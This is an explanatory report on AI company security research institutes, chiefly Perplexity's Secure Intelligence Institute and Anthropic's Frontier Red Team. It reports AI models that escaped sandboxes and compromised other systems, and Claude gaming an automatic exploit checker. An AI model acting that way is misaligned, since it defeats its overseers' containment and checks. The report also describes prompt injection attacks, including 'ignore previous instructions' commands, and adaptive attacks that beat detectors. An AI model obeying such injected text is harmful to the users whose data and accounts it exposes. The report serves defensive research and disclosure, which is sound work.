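# How AI companies organise internal security research institutes and connect them with universities

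## What a company security research institute does and how academics join one

An AI company's security research institute is a named unit that does original research on attacks and defences, beyond the daily work of protecting the company. One example is the Secure Intelligence Institute at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser. Perplexity's job advert *Member of Technical Staff* lists three goals for the institute: to advance research on the security of frontier AI (the most capable current systems), to use that research to improve Perplexity's own systems, and to share knowledge and resources with the wider field. Other AI companies do comparable work under other names, and some have brought in university professors to lead or staff it. Most doubts about these units arise because a professor's standing depends on publishing findings that others can check, while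 a company often has commercial reasons, and occasionally good security reasons, to keep a finding quiet.

An organisation's name is a poor guide to whether it is a company security research institute. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the US nonprofit founded a "Frontier Security Institute" in June 2026 to connect AI developers with the national security establishment. No AI company owns it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team fits the definition well, although its name doesn't include "institute".

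### Units that look similar

The corporate security team, usually under a chief information security officer, guards the company's networks, accounts and model files. It works on current threats to the company, and most of what it learns stays inside. A research institute can spend months on a system the company does not own. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes such a case from 2026. The team set Mythos, an Anthropic model, to work on HAWK, a candidate in the US government's search for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In 60 hours, Mythos improved the best known attack on it, in effect halving its key strength. The result was useful to cryptographers but did not make Anthropic's own network more secure.

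A product team builds security features into products that customers use. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, contains an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) described two of its protections: a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode", which keeps the user alert while the agent is on sensitive sites. Research may inform such features or show that they fail, but the people who build them work towards a release date. The division between the teams is not always clear. When OpenAI explained in December 2025 how it meant to make the Atlas agent trustworthy, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, on the plans for the product.

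Government bodies do some of the same technical work as company institutes, but for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it took its new name and a stronger focus on security risks, according to the trade association techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it tests leading models before their release. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent for public bodies with the expertise to act (Narayan, 2026). The comparison is a little generous, since the institute owes much of its access to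 "close collaborations" with the companies whose models it tests, although it is funded by the state and no AI company can close it.

### AI security, AI safety and why one unit often handles both

AI security means protecting AI systems, their users and their data against deliberate attack or misuse. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. Usage varies considerably. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose limiting "safety" to unintended harm, and they note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use as a safety problem.

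They use an example from computer networking to show that a defence against accidents can be useless against an adversary, even when the task looks the same. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob recomputes it, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has damaged the message. But an adversary can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To detect this, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which Alice computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

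Red teams, which test a system by acting as an adversary would, do much of the practical work on both problems. Microsoft's red team has attacked more than 100 of the company's generative AI products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a single scheme of threats that covers both safety and security risks. The team imitates real attacks on whole products, whereas a standard benchmark would test only the model.

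Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of the user. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts a demonstration inside OpenAI in which the attacker, a program, planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent read the inbox, followed the email's hidden instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company automates its red teaming with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to find such attacks before outsiders do.

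That case would be hard to assign to only one of two departments. It is a security matter because somebody attacked the system. But the attack worked because the agent could not tell whose instructions to follow, and that would also worry a researcher who had never thought about attackers. Lin and colleagues trace the connection in both directions, with a hijacker who takes over a self-driving car and causes a crash, and a propagandist who exploits a model's known bias.

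A larger example came in October 2026, when 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped sandboxes (closed testing environments) and compromised other organisations' systems. The signatories say one can read these incidents as evidence that alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) needs more work, or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary cybersecurity practice. They ask for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes.

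So there are good reasons for a joint safety and security unit, though the two aims can conflict. Openness about how a model works helps people find its accidental faults, but it can also show attackers its weaknesses. The Norwegian research organisation Simula announced an independent centre for both subjects, set up in February 2026, in which each has its own professor and host laboratory. The centre's page, Simula's *CAISS*, gives the familiar reason for combining them, which is that a security breach can lead to a safety incident and poor safety measures can allow a breach.

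### What each side has that the other lacks

A company has live systems with real users, records of real attacks, large amounts of computing power, and engineers who can change the product. Outsiders can approximate some of this, but they could not have repeated the HAWK work without a model of similar strength. A company can also offer high pay, such as the $220,000 to $405,000 a year plus equity in Perplexity's advert. Equity matters for independence as well as recruitment, because it ties a researcher's wealth to the company's value.

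Universities offer peer review, in which experts with no stake in the result check a paper before it is published. They also offer students and time for long projects. The US National Science Foundation, for example, is funding a Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, in which Purdue University takes part, from October 2022 to September 2027. The grant began two months before ChatGPT came out, and few plans at AI companies have lasted as long. Universities also give academics the freedom to publish and to criticise. A professor whose only employer is a university can sign a letter about the carelessness of AI developers without asking those developers for permission.

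### Six ways for an academic to take part

The usual terms are these, although individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Full move to the company | The company, in salary and often equity | The company |
| Research leave | The company, for the time it receives; the university, for any time the professor still gives it | The company for work there; the professor for university work |
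| Dual appointment | Both employers, each for its share | Whichever employer the work belongs to, which the contracts have to settle |
| Grant | A company, government or foundation pays the university | Usually the academic, though a sponsor may ask to see drafts |
| Fellowship | A company or foundation supports one person for a fixed term | The terms decide; company review is likely if the fellow uses internal models or data |
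| Unpaid outside review | Nobody, beyond the reviewer's normal employer | The reviewer writes the verdict; the company decides what to show |

A company that has control normally exercises it through publication review, an internal check on whether and when a paper may appear. An academic who moves fully to the company accepts that check and gives up the university post. Research leave, whether full time or part time, lets the academic keep the post. Ninghui Li, the director of Perplexity's institute, has been on part-time leave from Purdue since February 2026, according to Li's staff page.

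A professor with a dual appointment holds a university post and a company post at once, with no set date for choosing between them. Academics disagree about whether one person can serve both employers well. The difficulty is clear in computer security, where the same idea may be useful to a student's thesis and to the company's next release.

Academics funded by grants stay at their university. Amazon became a founding sponsor of Carnegie Mellon University's Cyber Autonomy Initiative in September 2026, according to the university's security institute, CyLab (2026). The initiative works on AI systems that find threats and defend networks. Such grants seldom let the sponsor veto papers. Any influence the sponsor has comes through the choice of topics and the researchers' hope that the grant will be renewed.

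Outside review is the least expensive way for a company to involve academics, and it gives the company the least control over the conclusion. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent several cryptographers its mathematical results on lattice cryptography, a leading family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks later the cryptographers published their own judgement, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's new attack on the current US standards would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, but that scaling up those standards in a certain way would increase their security much more slowly than experts had believed. They also urged AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted.

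The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its site doesn't mention payment. A few list both a university and a company. Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic and had to clarify that it was "not an Anthropic group" (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Otto found no rules on the group's site about how it picks cases or publishes findings. Its independence therefore rests mainly on its members' considerable reputations and on their having other jobs.

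### Five questions about independence

A professor's contract covers only that professor. How independently the whole unit can act depends on its place in the company, which can be judged from its purpose, whom its head reports to, who decides what it may publish, who can cut its budget or close it, and how its results reach products.

Suppose a researcher at a company's institute discovers, six days before the launch of the company's new browser agent, that one hidden line in a calendar invitation makes the agent send the user's saved passwords to a stranger. Her discovery does not automatically stop the launch. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, every such agent will be released with some weakness of this type, so somebody has to judge whether this one is serious enough to delay the launch.

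Her first resource is the mandate, the written statement of what the unit is for and whom it serves. Perplexity's three goals would all apply to her discovery, and in launch week they would conflict. She would publish a paper to advance research, fix the flaw quietly to protect the product, and warn the wider field early because rival browsers may have the same flaw. Brave, a browser company that earlier disclosed a flaw in Comet, has warned that all AI browsers are open to such attacks. If the mandate ranks the goals, or names users as the people the unit serves, she can cite it in the meeting instead of relying only on persuasion.

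Who attends the meeting about a security flaw depends on the institute's reporting line, the chain of managers who set its goals, budget and staffing. If the institute's director reports to the executive who promised the launch date, the person weighing the flaw is also the one a delay would hurt most. That executive may still decide well, but reporting to the chief executive or a board committee at least gives the decision to someone who has other things to protect.

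An academic at the institute may find a security flaw in a product that the company launches anyway. There is a reasonable case for making her wait to publish until the flaw is repaired, since an earlier paper would show thieves how to exploit it. Security researchers usually handle this with a disclosure deadline, a fixed period after which a flaw becomes public whether or not anyone has repaired it. This lets the company delay her paper without being able to block it. If she instead needs permission each time, and nobody has to give it by any date, the company can delay publication indefinitely, and outsiders who read the institute's papers will see only the flaws that the company was willing to reveal.

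The power to cut the unit's budget or close it may have no visible effect that week. It affects people later, mostly because they anticipate its use. A director who expects the executive in charge of the launch to have a say in next year's funding may soften a report without being ordered to. A professor on leave has some protection because they can return to their university post, but a researcher who answered a job advert does not. A unit can therefore have an independent-minded head and cautious staff.

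A researcher can be free to publish and still have no effect on products. Her influence depends on whether an engineer has to respond to her report, by when, and whether anyone in her unit can delay a release. In the resignation case, the route from research to product was short. OpenAI says it trained the next version of Atlas directly against attacks of that kind. A short route is plainly better for users, but it also makes researchers less independent, because those who spend their weeks repairing a product come to share the product team's deadlines and may start to see the product's flaws as that team does.

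## Perplexity's Secure Intelligence Institute

Perplexity launched its Secure Intelligence Institute between February and early March 2026. Its first director, Ninghui Li, a computer scientist at Purdue University, joined the company in February. By 9 March the institute had its own email address, which appears on Perplexity's reply to a US standards agency, and by 21 March it was hiring. ACTION, a government-funded research institute on AI for cyber defence to which Li also belongs, wrote on its website that the new institute would combine Perplexity's existing AI safety work into one programme and involve researchers from universities and other companies. Its research would include user authentication, privacy tools that ordinary people can manage, machine learning that withstands attacks, and the defence of AI agents.

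In its job advert, Perplexity listed the institute's three goals as advancing research, improving the company's systems and sharing knowledge, but did not rank them. It also told applicants that they would turn research into improvements that "protect and defend Perplexity's users". A researcher who objected to a launch could cite that line, but the advert is not a charter, and Perplexity did not explain in it who decides what to do when a paper would reflect badly on a product.

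The goals usually support each other, and Perplexity has a commercial reason to pursue all of them. According to OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, the company has no frontier models of its own and must give customers a reason to pay it instead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A reputation for safe agents is one such reason. Perplexity therefore gains much more from publishing a good defence than from publishing evidence that its own browser is easy to attack, which makes such evidence worth looking for in the institute's papers.

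### A director with two employers

Li took only part-time leave, so he kept most of his commitments at Purdue. In July 2026 his staff page still described him as associate head of the computer science department. He leads Purdue's part of the federally funded Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, in which eight universities study how to protect data while it is being processed. He also works on ACTION, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds until May 2028. The network equipment company Cisco is funding another of his projects until December 2026, on whether an attacker can work out which data was used to train certain AI models.

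Li's standing in the profession is unusually high. He has chaired the security group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, and the steering committee of CCS, the ACM's leading security conference. He has also edited one of its journals. His record helps Perplexity recruit. If his peers caught him burying a result or inflating a score, his reputation at Purdue and in the profession would suffer long after he had left the company. That risk is probably the best protection for the institute's independence visible to outsiders.

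The leave also creates conflicts of interest. For example, a doctoral student of Li's at Purdue might discover an attack that works on Comet, Perplexity's browser. Li should help her publish quickly because he is her adviser, but as the institute's director he may want the flaw fixed first, and he may know from confidential meetings how long the fix will take. US universities generally require professors to disclose outside work, and the NSF requires the universities it funds to have a conflict-of-interest policy, so Purdue has presumably agreed terms with him. Neither Li's page nor ACTION's account of the launch gives those terms. Both omit how much of his week goes to Perplexity, whether he owns shares in it, who would own an idea that draws on both jobs, and whether he would step aside in a case like the student's.

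### Whom the institute hires

Perplexity asks applicants for a doctorate in computing with a focus on security or privacy, or equivalent research experience. It also asks for papers at the field's top conferences, naming IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. These conferences reject most submissions, and accepted papers count heavily in academic hiring. People with such a record can usually return to a university, but only if they keep publishing, so a company that wants to hire them has to let them publish a reasonable number of papers. Perplexity lists publishing at leading venues among the job's duties.

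The other duties are closer to engineering. Staff work out how someone might attack a browser, a search product or an agent, then build defences and tests to measure how well they work. They work with a separate Security Engineering team to put results into products, and with an external network of academic and industry researchers.

This arrangement should help users, because the person who finds a flaw can help repair it. It may be less good for research with no immediate use, since a researcher could spend months on a fix that no conference would accept as a paper. In the advert, Perplexity asks for people who can work with "high independence" but does not promise them any time for questions of their own.

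### BrowseSafe

Perplexity and Purdue researchers were working together before the institute existed. In November 2025, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector of prompt injection in web pages and a benchmark that others can use to test their own detectors. Two of the six authors, Kaiyuan Zhang (listed first) and Li (listed last), were affiliated with Purdue, and the other four with Perplexity. This collaboration may well have led to Li's appointment three months later.

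The benchmark has 14,719 pages. Zhang and colleagues first studied a sample of 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to learn how the pages that agents read are typically laid out. To make a test page, they took text from a real website, removed identifying details and wrapped it in HTML, the code that describes a web page, in one of eight styles. They then added "distractors", harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as a hidden form field that holds a security token. If every page with hidden text were malicious, a detector could get a high score just by looking for hidden text.

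Finally, the researchers planted attacks in the malicious pages. Some are hidden in parts of the page that human visitors never see. Others are in visible paragraphs, which a language model rewrote so that the malicious instruction fit the page's subject. The most obvious attacks are commands to ignore previous instructions. The most subtle look like routine notices, such as one saying that customer service updates now go to a new email address, which resembles the company's real one closely but belongs to the attacker.

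Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors on these pages and averaged their balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of clean pages it passes. The average was about 92% for attacks in hidden data fields and about 75% for attacks in visible paragraphs. It was 85% for explicit commands and 75% for stealthy wording. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect, at 76%. The average fell from 90% on pages without distractors to 81% on pages with three, though only 44 of the test pages had none.

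Their own detector is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further, on 11,039 of the pages and kept the other 3,680 for testing. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

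| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 0.863 | 0.935 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.792 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.866 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 0.796 | 0.994 | 0.664 |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 0.360 | 0.983 | 0.221 |

BrowseSafe had the best F1 score and took less than a second per page. Sonnet 4.5 took between 23 and 36 seconds, which is far too long for an agent that may read dozens of pages in one task. BrowseSafe's lead in F1 comes from its precision. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, caught slightly more attacks but raised many more false alarms.

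The comparison also favours BrowseSafe because it had trained on thousands of pages from the same process that produced the test, while the large general models had only a written prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that most of the other models would equal or beat theirs after the same training. They also retrained their detector without some categories of page, then tested it on those categories. Its F1 score rose to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack. When the attacks were in unfamiliar parts of the page, it fell to 0.788, well below GPT-5. This lowest score may be the most relevant, because real attackers can choose where to put an attack.

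Perplexity released the model and the test pages publicly. The documentation for Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench* gives the data an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The New Indian reported that the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced the release on 3 December 2025 with a chart that put BrowseSafe first. The Decoder gave the detection rate as 91% and considered the nearly 10% of attacks that got through too many for real-world use. The published recall of 0.841 means that almost 16% got through, so the criticism was too mild.

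Lasso Security, an outside company, later tested the released model and got attacks past it, according to NHIMG's *BrowseSafe prompt injection shows runtime guardrails still fail*.

### Why most alarms would be false

About half of the benchmark's test pages are malicious. On the web the proportion is far lower, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an attack. A detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, so it wrongly flags one clean page in 100. An agent reads a million pages. A hundred of them are malicious, and the detector catches 90. The other 999,900 are clean, and it flags 9,999 of those. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct, which is fewer than one in 100. For recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a proportion *p* of malicious pages, the formula is:

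share of alarms that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

BrowseSafe's published rates give a worse result. Zhang and colleagues write that they set the detector to a false-positive rate of 1%, but their other figures imply about 1.8%. (Balanced accuracy of 0.912 and recall of 0.841 imply about 1.7%, and the precision figure implies slightly more.) At 1.8%, a million pages with 100 malicious ones among them would produce 84 correct alarms and about 18,000 false ones. About one alarm in 215 would be correct, compared with 97.8% of alarms in the benchmark. For half of the alarms to be correct, about one page in 48 would have to be malicious.

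False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent reads 30 clean pages and the errors are independent, the detector has a 42% chance of blocking at least one page.

When BrowseSafe flags a page, the system withholds it and gives the agent a short notice instead, so that the agent can try something else and inform the user. Zhang and colleagues also suggest sending doubtful cases to a slower and more capable model. These measures make false alarms less disruptive, but someone at the company still has to decide how much inconvenience users will accept for more protection. Zhang and colleagues note that a system that handles alarms efficiently could operate with a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10%, and would then catch considerably more attacks.

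### Real attacks and private pages

By October 2026 Perplexity had evidence from actual use. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages as suspicious. The team added a sample of pages that matched simple text patterns and removed duplicates, which left 1.09 million pages. Three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each voted twice on whether a page contained a real injection. For only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, at least four of the six votes were yes.

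The sample also includes the pages from the text patterns, so the percentage is not the classifier's precision. But even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed injection, at most about 11% of its alarms on distinct pages would have been correct. If the three models' judgments were accurate, the great majority of the alarms in a working product were false, much as the calculation predicts.

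A university could not have collected this material, and Perplexity could not simply release it because some of the pages were shared documents and emails. Chen and colleagues first masked personal details in the pages with the model from PII-TRACE, another recent work by Zhang, Li and five colleagues. PII-TRACE, from September 2026, is a benchmark for detecting personal information in long conversations with a language model, where context often determines whether a detail identifies someone. After the masking, another model rewrote each page with fictional names and brands but left the attacker's injected text unchanged, and people checked about a tenth of the results.

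The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from the live web. These real injections are a clear improvement on BrowseSafe, whose attacks were all synthetic. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector cannot succeed by learning, for instance, that attacks tend to appear on forums.

Frontier models raised many false alarms on the new pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the prompted models, about 0.91, but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which had an F1 score of 0.98 on full HTML and a false-positive rate of 1.35%. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models cost at least 19 dollars. On simplified versions of the pages, which many agents read instead of full HTML, its F1 score was about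 0.93 and it wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of clean pages. Even with a false-positive rate of 1.35%, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct if one page in 10,000 were malicious.

A better detection prompt might narrow the gap between the detectors. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to help check that the clean pages contained no attacks. When they later gave Sonnet 5 the standard detection prompt, it flagged 21% to 28% of those pages as attacks, so much of the frontier models' false-alarm rate may come from that prompt.

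The most worrying results concern attackers who can revise their attacks. Chen and colleagues tested seven AI models as agents against injections from the benchmark. The original attacks succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks. The team then let an automated attacker see how each agent had responded and revise the attack, with up to 64 attempts. Success rates rose to between 31% against Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2. In about three quarters of the cases in which a model obeyed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test.

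BrowseSafe-Guard did not help much against such an attacker. When the team placed it in front of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate of the revised attacks fell from 94% to 84%, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 98% to 91%. The team reported these results in an appendix, but publishing them at all suggests that Perplexity wanted more than good publicity.

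The team did not publish a comparable figure for Comet. All seven agents it tested use other companies' models, and the tests ran in a simulated environment that the team built. The results are relevant to Perplexity's users because its products also depend on outside models, but they do not show how often a determined attacker would succeed against Comet itself. There may be a good security reason for keeping that number private. It would also be the most commercially awkward number in the paper. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team measured it or, if it did, which of these reasons led it not to publish.

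### Advice to a standards agency

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which invited comments on how to secure AI agents. Companies often follow NIST's guidance even when no law obliges them to. The institute prepared Perplexity's reply, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a lightly adapted version in March as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

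Li and colleagues begin from the old computer security principle of keeping code and data apart. A mail program can display a message containing the words "delete all files" without deleting anything, because it treats the message as data. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence, and any part of it may influence what the model does next. Developers train models to give their own instructions priority over a web page's. Li and colleagues describe this priority as a learned convention, and a clever attacker may be able to overcome it.

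They therefore recommend several layers of defence. Detectors such as BrowseSafe screen the input, and training makes the model harder to mislead. Sandboxes and monitoring limit what an agent can do after an attack has succeeded. Finally, ordinary code should block certain actions whatever the model produces, for example by capping the number of payments in an hour. They consider this last layer essential because its rules do not depend on a model's judgement. Although Perplexity had released a detector three months earlier, they write that input detection and model training do not offer reliable protection on their own. They also acknowledge the false-alarm problem.

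For the sandbox layer, they point to AgentSandbox, which Zhang, Li and four others proposed in 2025 for agents that act as personal assistants. It applies design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. One is least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Another is complete mediation, under which the system checks every attempt to use a resource. An assistant booking a restaurant table, for example, might be able to read one evening of the user's calendar but not access their bank account, so a malicious line on the restaurant's page could do only limited harm.

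Li and colleagues also discuss CaMeL, a design from other researchers in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while another reads emails and web pages but cannot change the plan. Li and colleagues think this works when someone can define in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate, but regard it as an open problem for general-purpose agents, whose users may ask for almost anything.

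Their proposals for permissions combine two existing ideas. Role-based access control, which NIST researchers originally developed, gives permissions to a role such as "travel booker" instead of to each agent. Risk-adaptive control adds a limit on the total risk an agent may take. The agent could then ask the user for approval only when an action exceeds a threshold the user has chosen. If it asks too often, people approve requests without reading them.

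The reply also contains a warning that fixed test sets can make a system look safer than it is, and a request for tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence. The warning applies to the same researchers' earlier work, BrowseSafe, whose benchmark was a fixed test set. BrowseSafe++ came seven months after the reply, and its revised attacks are the kind of test they had requested.

The choice of examples is less reassuring. Li and colleagues illustrate the dangers of agents mainly with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and cite two recorded vulnerabilities in it. At its first developer conference, Perplexity promoted its own new software as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw. One innocent explanation is that OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can check the claims about it. But Li and colleagues describe no incident from Perplexity's own products, although Brave had already disclosed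 a flaw in the company's Comet browser. The document sent to NIST is technically serious, but Perplexity had an interest in how the agency saw its competitors.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the reply to NIST, along with OpenAI's reply to the same request. NIST has published an overview of all the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues.

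### Who controls the institute's work

Perplexity's published security research does not all come from the institute, and the name rarely appears on the papers.

| Work | Date | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSandbox | 2025 | Earlier research by Zhang, Li and four others |
| BrowseSafe | November 2025 | Earlier; Li and Zhang took part from Purdue |
| Reply to NIST | March 2026 | Direct: the institute is the contact for correspondence |
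| PII-TRACE | September 2026 | Probable: Li is the last author |
| BrowseSafe++ | October 2026 | Probable: Li is the last author and lists both employers |

Authors' affiliations show the institute's close ties to universities. Kaiyuan Zhang listed only Purdue in November 2025, both Purdue and Perplexity in March 2026, and Perplexity and Rutgers University by October. BrowseSafe++ has nine authors, four of whom list a university as well as the company. As a result, many of the outsiders best placed to criticise Perplexity's browser security now have a connection with the company.

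Peer review has provided some independent checking. Chen and colleagues list BrowseSafe as a 2026 paper at the Conference on Language Modeling, a respectable venue but not one of the four security conferences that Perplexity names in its advert. Reviewers at those conferences would probably have pressed harder on adaptive attacks.

Perplexity has not explained in the advert or the papers who approves a manuscript before publication, or how long approval can take. The reply to NIST carries a copyright notice in the company's name, so the company controls at least that text. The published record shows that the institute's researchers can report weaknesses in their own detector, but it contains no case in which they reported a serious weakness in a Perplexity product before the company had repaired it, or against the company's wishes. A suppressed paper would leave no public trace, so there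 may have been no such dispute, or the researchers may have lost one.

Li's reporting line is not public either, and the only clues are indirect. A copy of the job advert lists the post in the "AI" department, and Perplexity co-founder Denis Yarats co-wrote both BrowseSafe papers. If senior managers work on the research, its findings can reach the people who run the product within days. Yarats's authorship also means that someone with a large financial stake in the company helped write the evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers are in a similar position when they test their own companies' models.

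The same sources give no budget, staff numbers or guaranteed period of funding for the institute. An NSF centre has an end date published in its grant, and Li's Purdue projects also have end dates. Without a similar commitment, Perplexity's management can presumably shrink or close the institute at any time.

Results seem to pass both ways between the institute and the product. Staff are supposed to work with Security Engineering on features that reach users, and a year of alarms from a working browser agent went into BrowseSafe++. However, none of the papers states that BrowseSafe or BrowseSafe-Guard now protects Comet. Perplexity also doesn't say in the advert whether an engineer has to act on a researcher's warning, or whether Li could delay a release.

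## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic builds its own models, most of which it names Claude, whereas Perplexity's researchers defend agents that run on other companies' models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies how the company's models could help a skilled attacker or defender. Anthropic describes the team's job as stress-testing AI systems to find the limits of their current abilities. In its security projects, the team often gives a model a task that normally takes a human expert a long time and measures how far the model gets.

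### The search for flaws in Firefox

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. According to Anthropic, its researchers wanted a harder, more realistic test, so they collected past flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Hundreds of millions of people use Firefox, and security researchers have examined its code for decades. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) cites Logan Graham, the head of the Frontier Red Team, as saying that if Claude could find serious undiscovered bugs even there, it would indicate something substantial about where these abilities were heading.

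The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced a surprisingly high percentage of the old flaws. But its training data might have included descriptions of them, in which case the test would partly have measured memory. The researchers therefore asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version of Firefox.

The researchers started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. It is easy to study separately, and it constantly handles untrusted code. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a "use after free", a bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who can put their own data in that memory may be able to control what the program does next. One researcher reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then checked it too. The researchers filed a report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug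 tracker, along with a repair that Claude had written and they had checked.

By the time the team had filed it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Human checking had become the slowest step. A Mozilla researcher contacted the team, compared methods and encouraged them to send all findings in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. In the end, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 code files and the team submitted 112 reports.

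Mozilla identified 22 security vulnerabilities in these reports. It rated 14 high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mozilla had asked for unfiltered results, and the other 90 or so reports described ordinary faults such as crashes and logic errors. Claude found the 14 high-severity flaws in two weeks, and they equal almost a fifth of the number that Mozilla repaired in Firefox in 2025.

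Mozilla fixed most of the bugs in Firefox 148, which it released in late February 2026, and left the rest for later versions. Some repairs took only hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*. Anthropic published its account on 6 March. Mozilla's engineers told the team they trusted the reports because each included a small test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed repair. Anthropic's published rules for reporting flaws to software maintainers follow usual industry practice for now, but the company warns that it may have to change them as models find bugs faster.

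### Could Claude use the flaws it had found?

The team then tested whether Claude could turn the bugs into working attacks. It gave Opus 4.6 the bugs and asked it to use them to read one file on a target machine and write another, which a web page should never be able to do. In about 350 attempts, costing roughly $4,000 in computing credits, Claude succeeded with only two of the bugs. Both attacks worked only in a test environment from which the team had removed some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox that limits what a compromised page can reach.

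Five members of the team analysed one of the two attacks in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They had to strengthen their automatic checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real attack. They repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, none of which succeeded, and call the result "an important early warning sign". Anthropic concluded that defenders had an advantage because finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, but did not expect this to last long. It has since released considerably stronger models, so these figures describe early 2026.

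The project was careful and useful security research. Mozilla, which had no reason to favour Anthropic, decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities and how serious they were. The project is weaker evidence of the team's independence, because the flaws were in another organisation's product and Anthropic lost nothing by revealing them. Anthropic also had a related product to sell. The same account mentions Claude Code Security, then in limited preview, which offers customers the same kind of bug-finding and repair. The finding that Claude could write a crude browser attack was less comfortable to publish, though it also advertised the model's capabilities.

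### A mandate to report candidly

In March 2026 Anthropic announced that the Frontier Red Team would become part of a new body, the Anthropic Institute. The institute also took in the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The three teams had about 30 people in all. Anthropic planned to add work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

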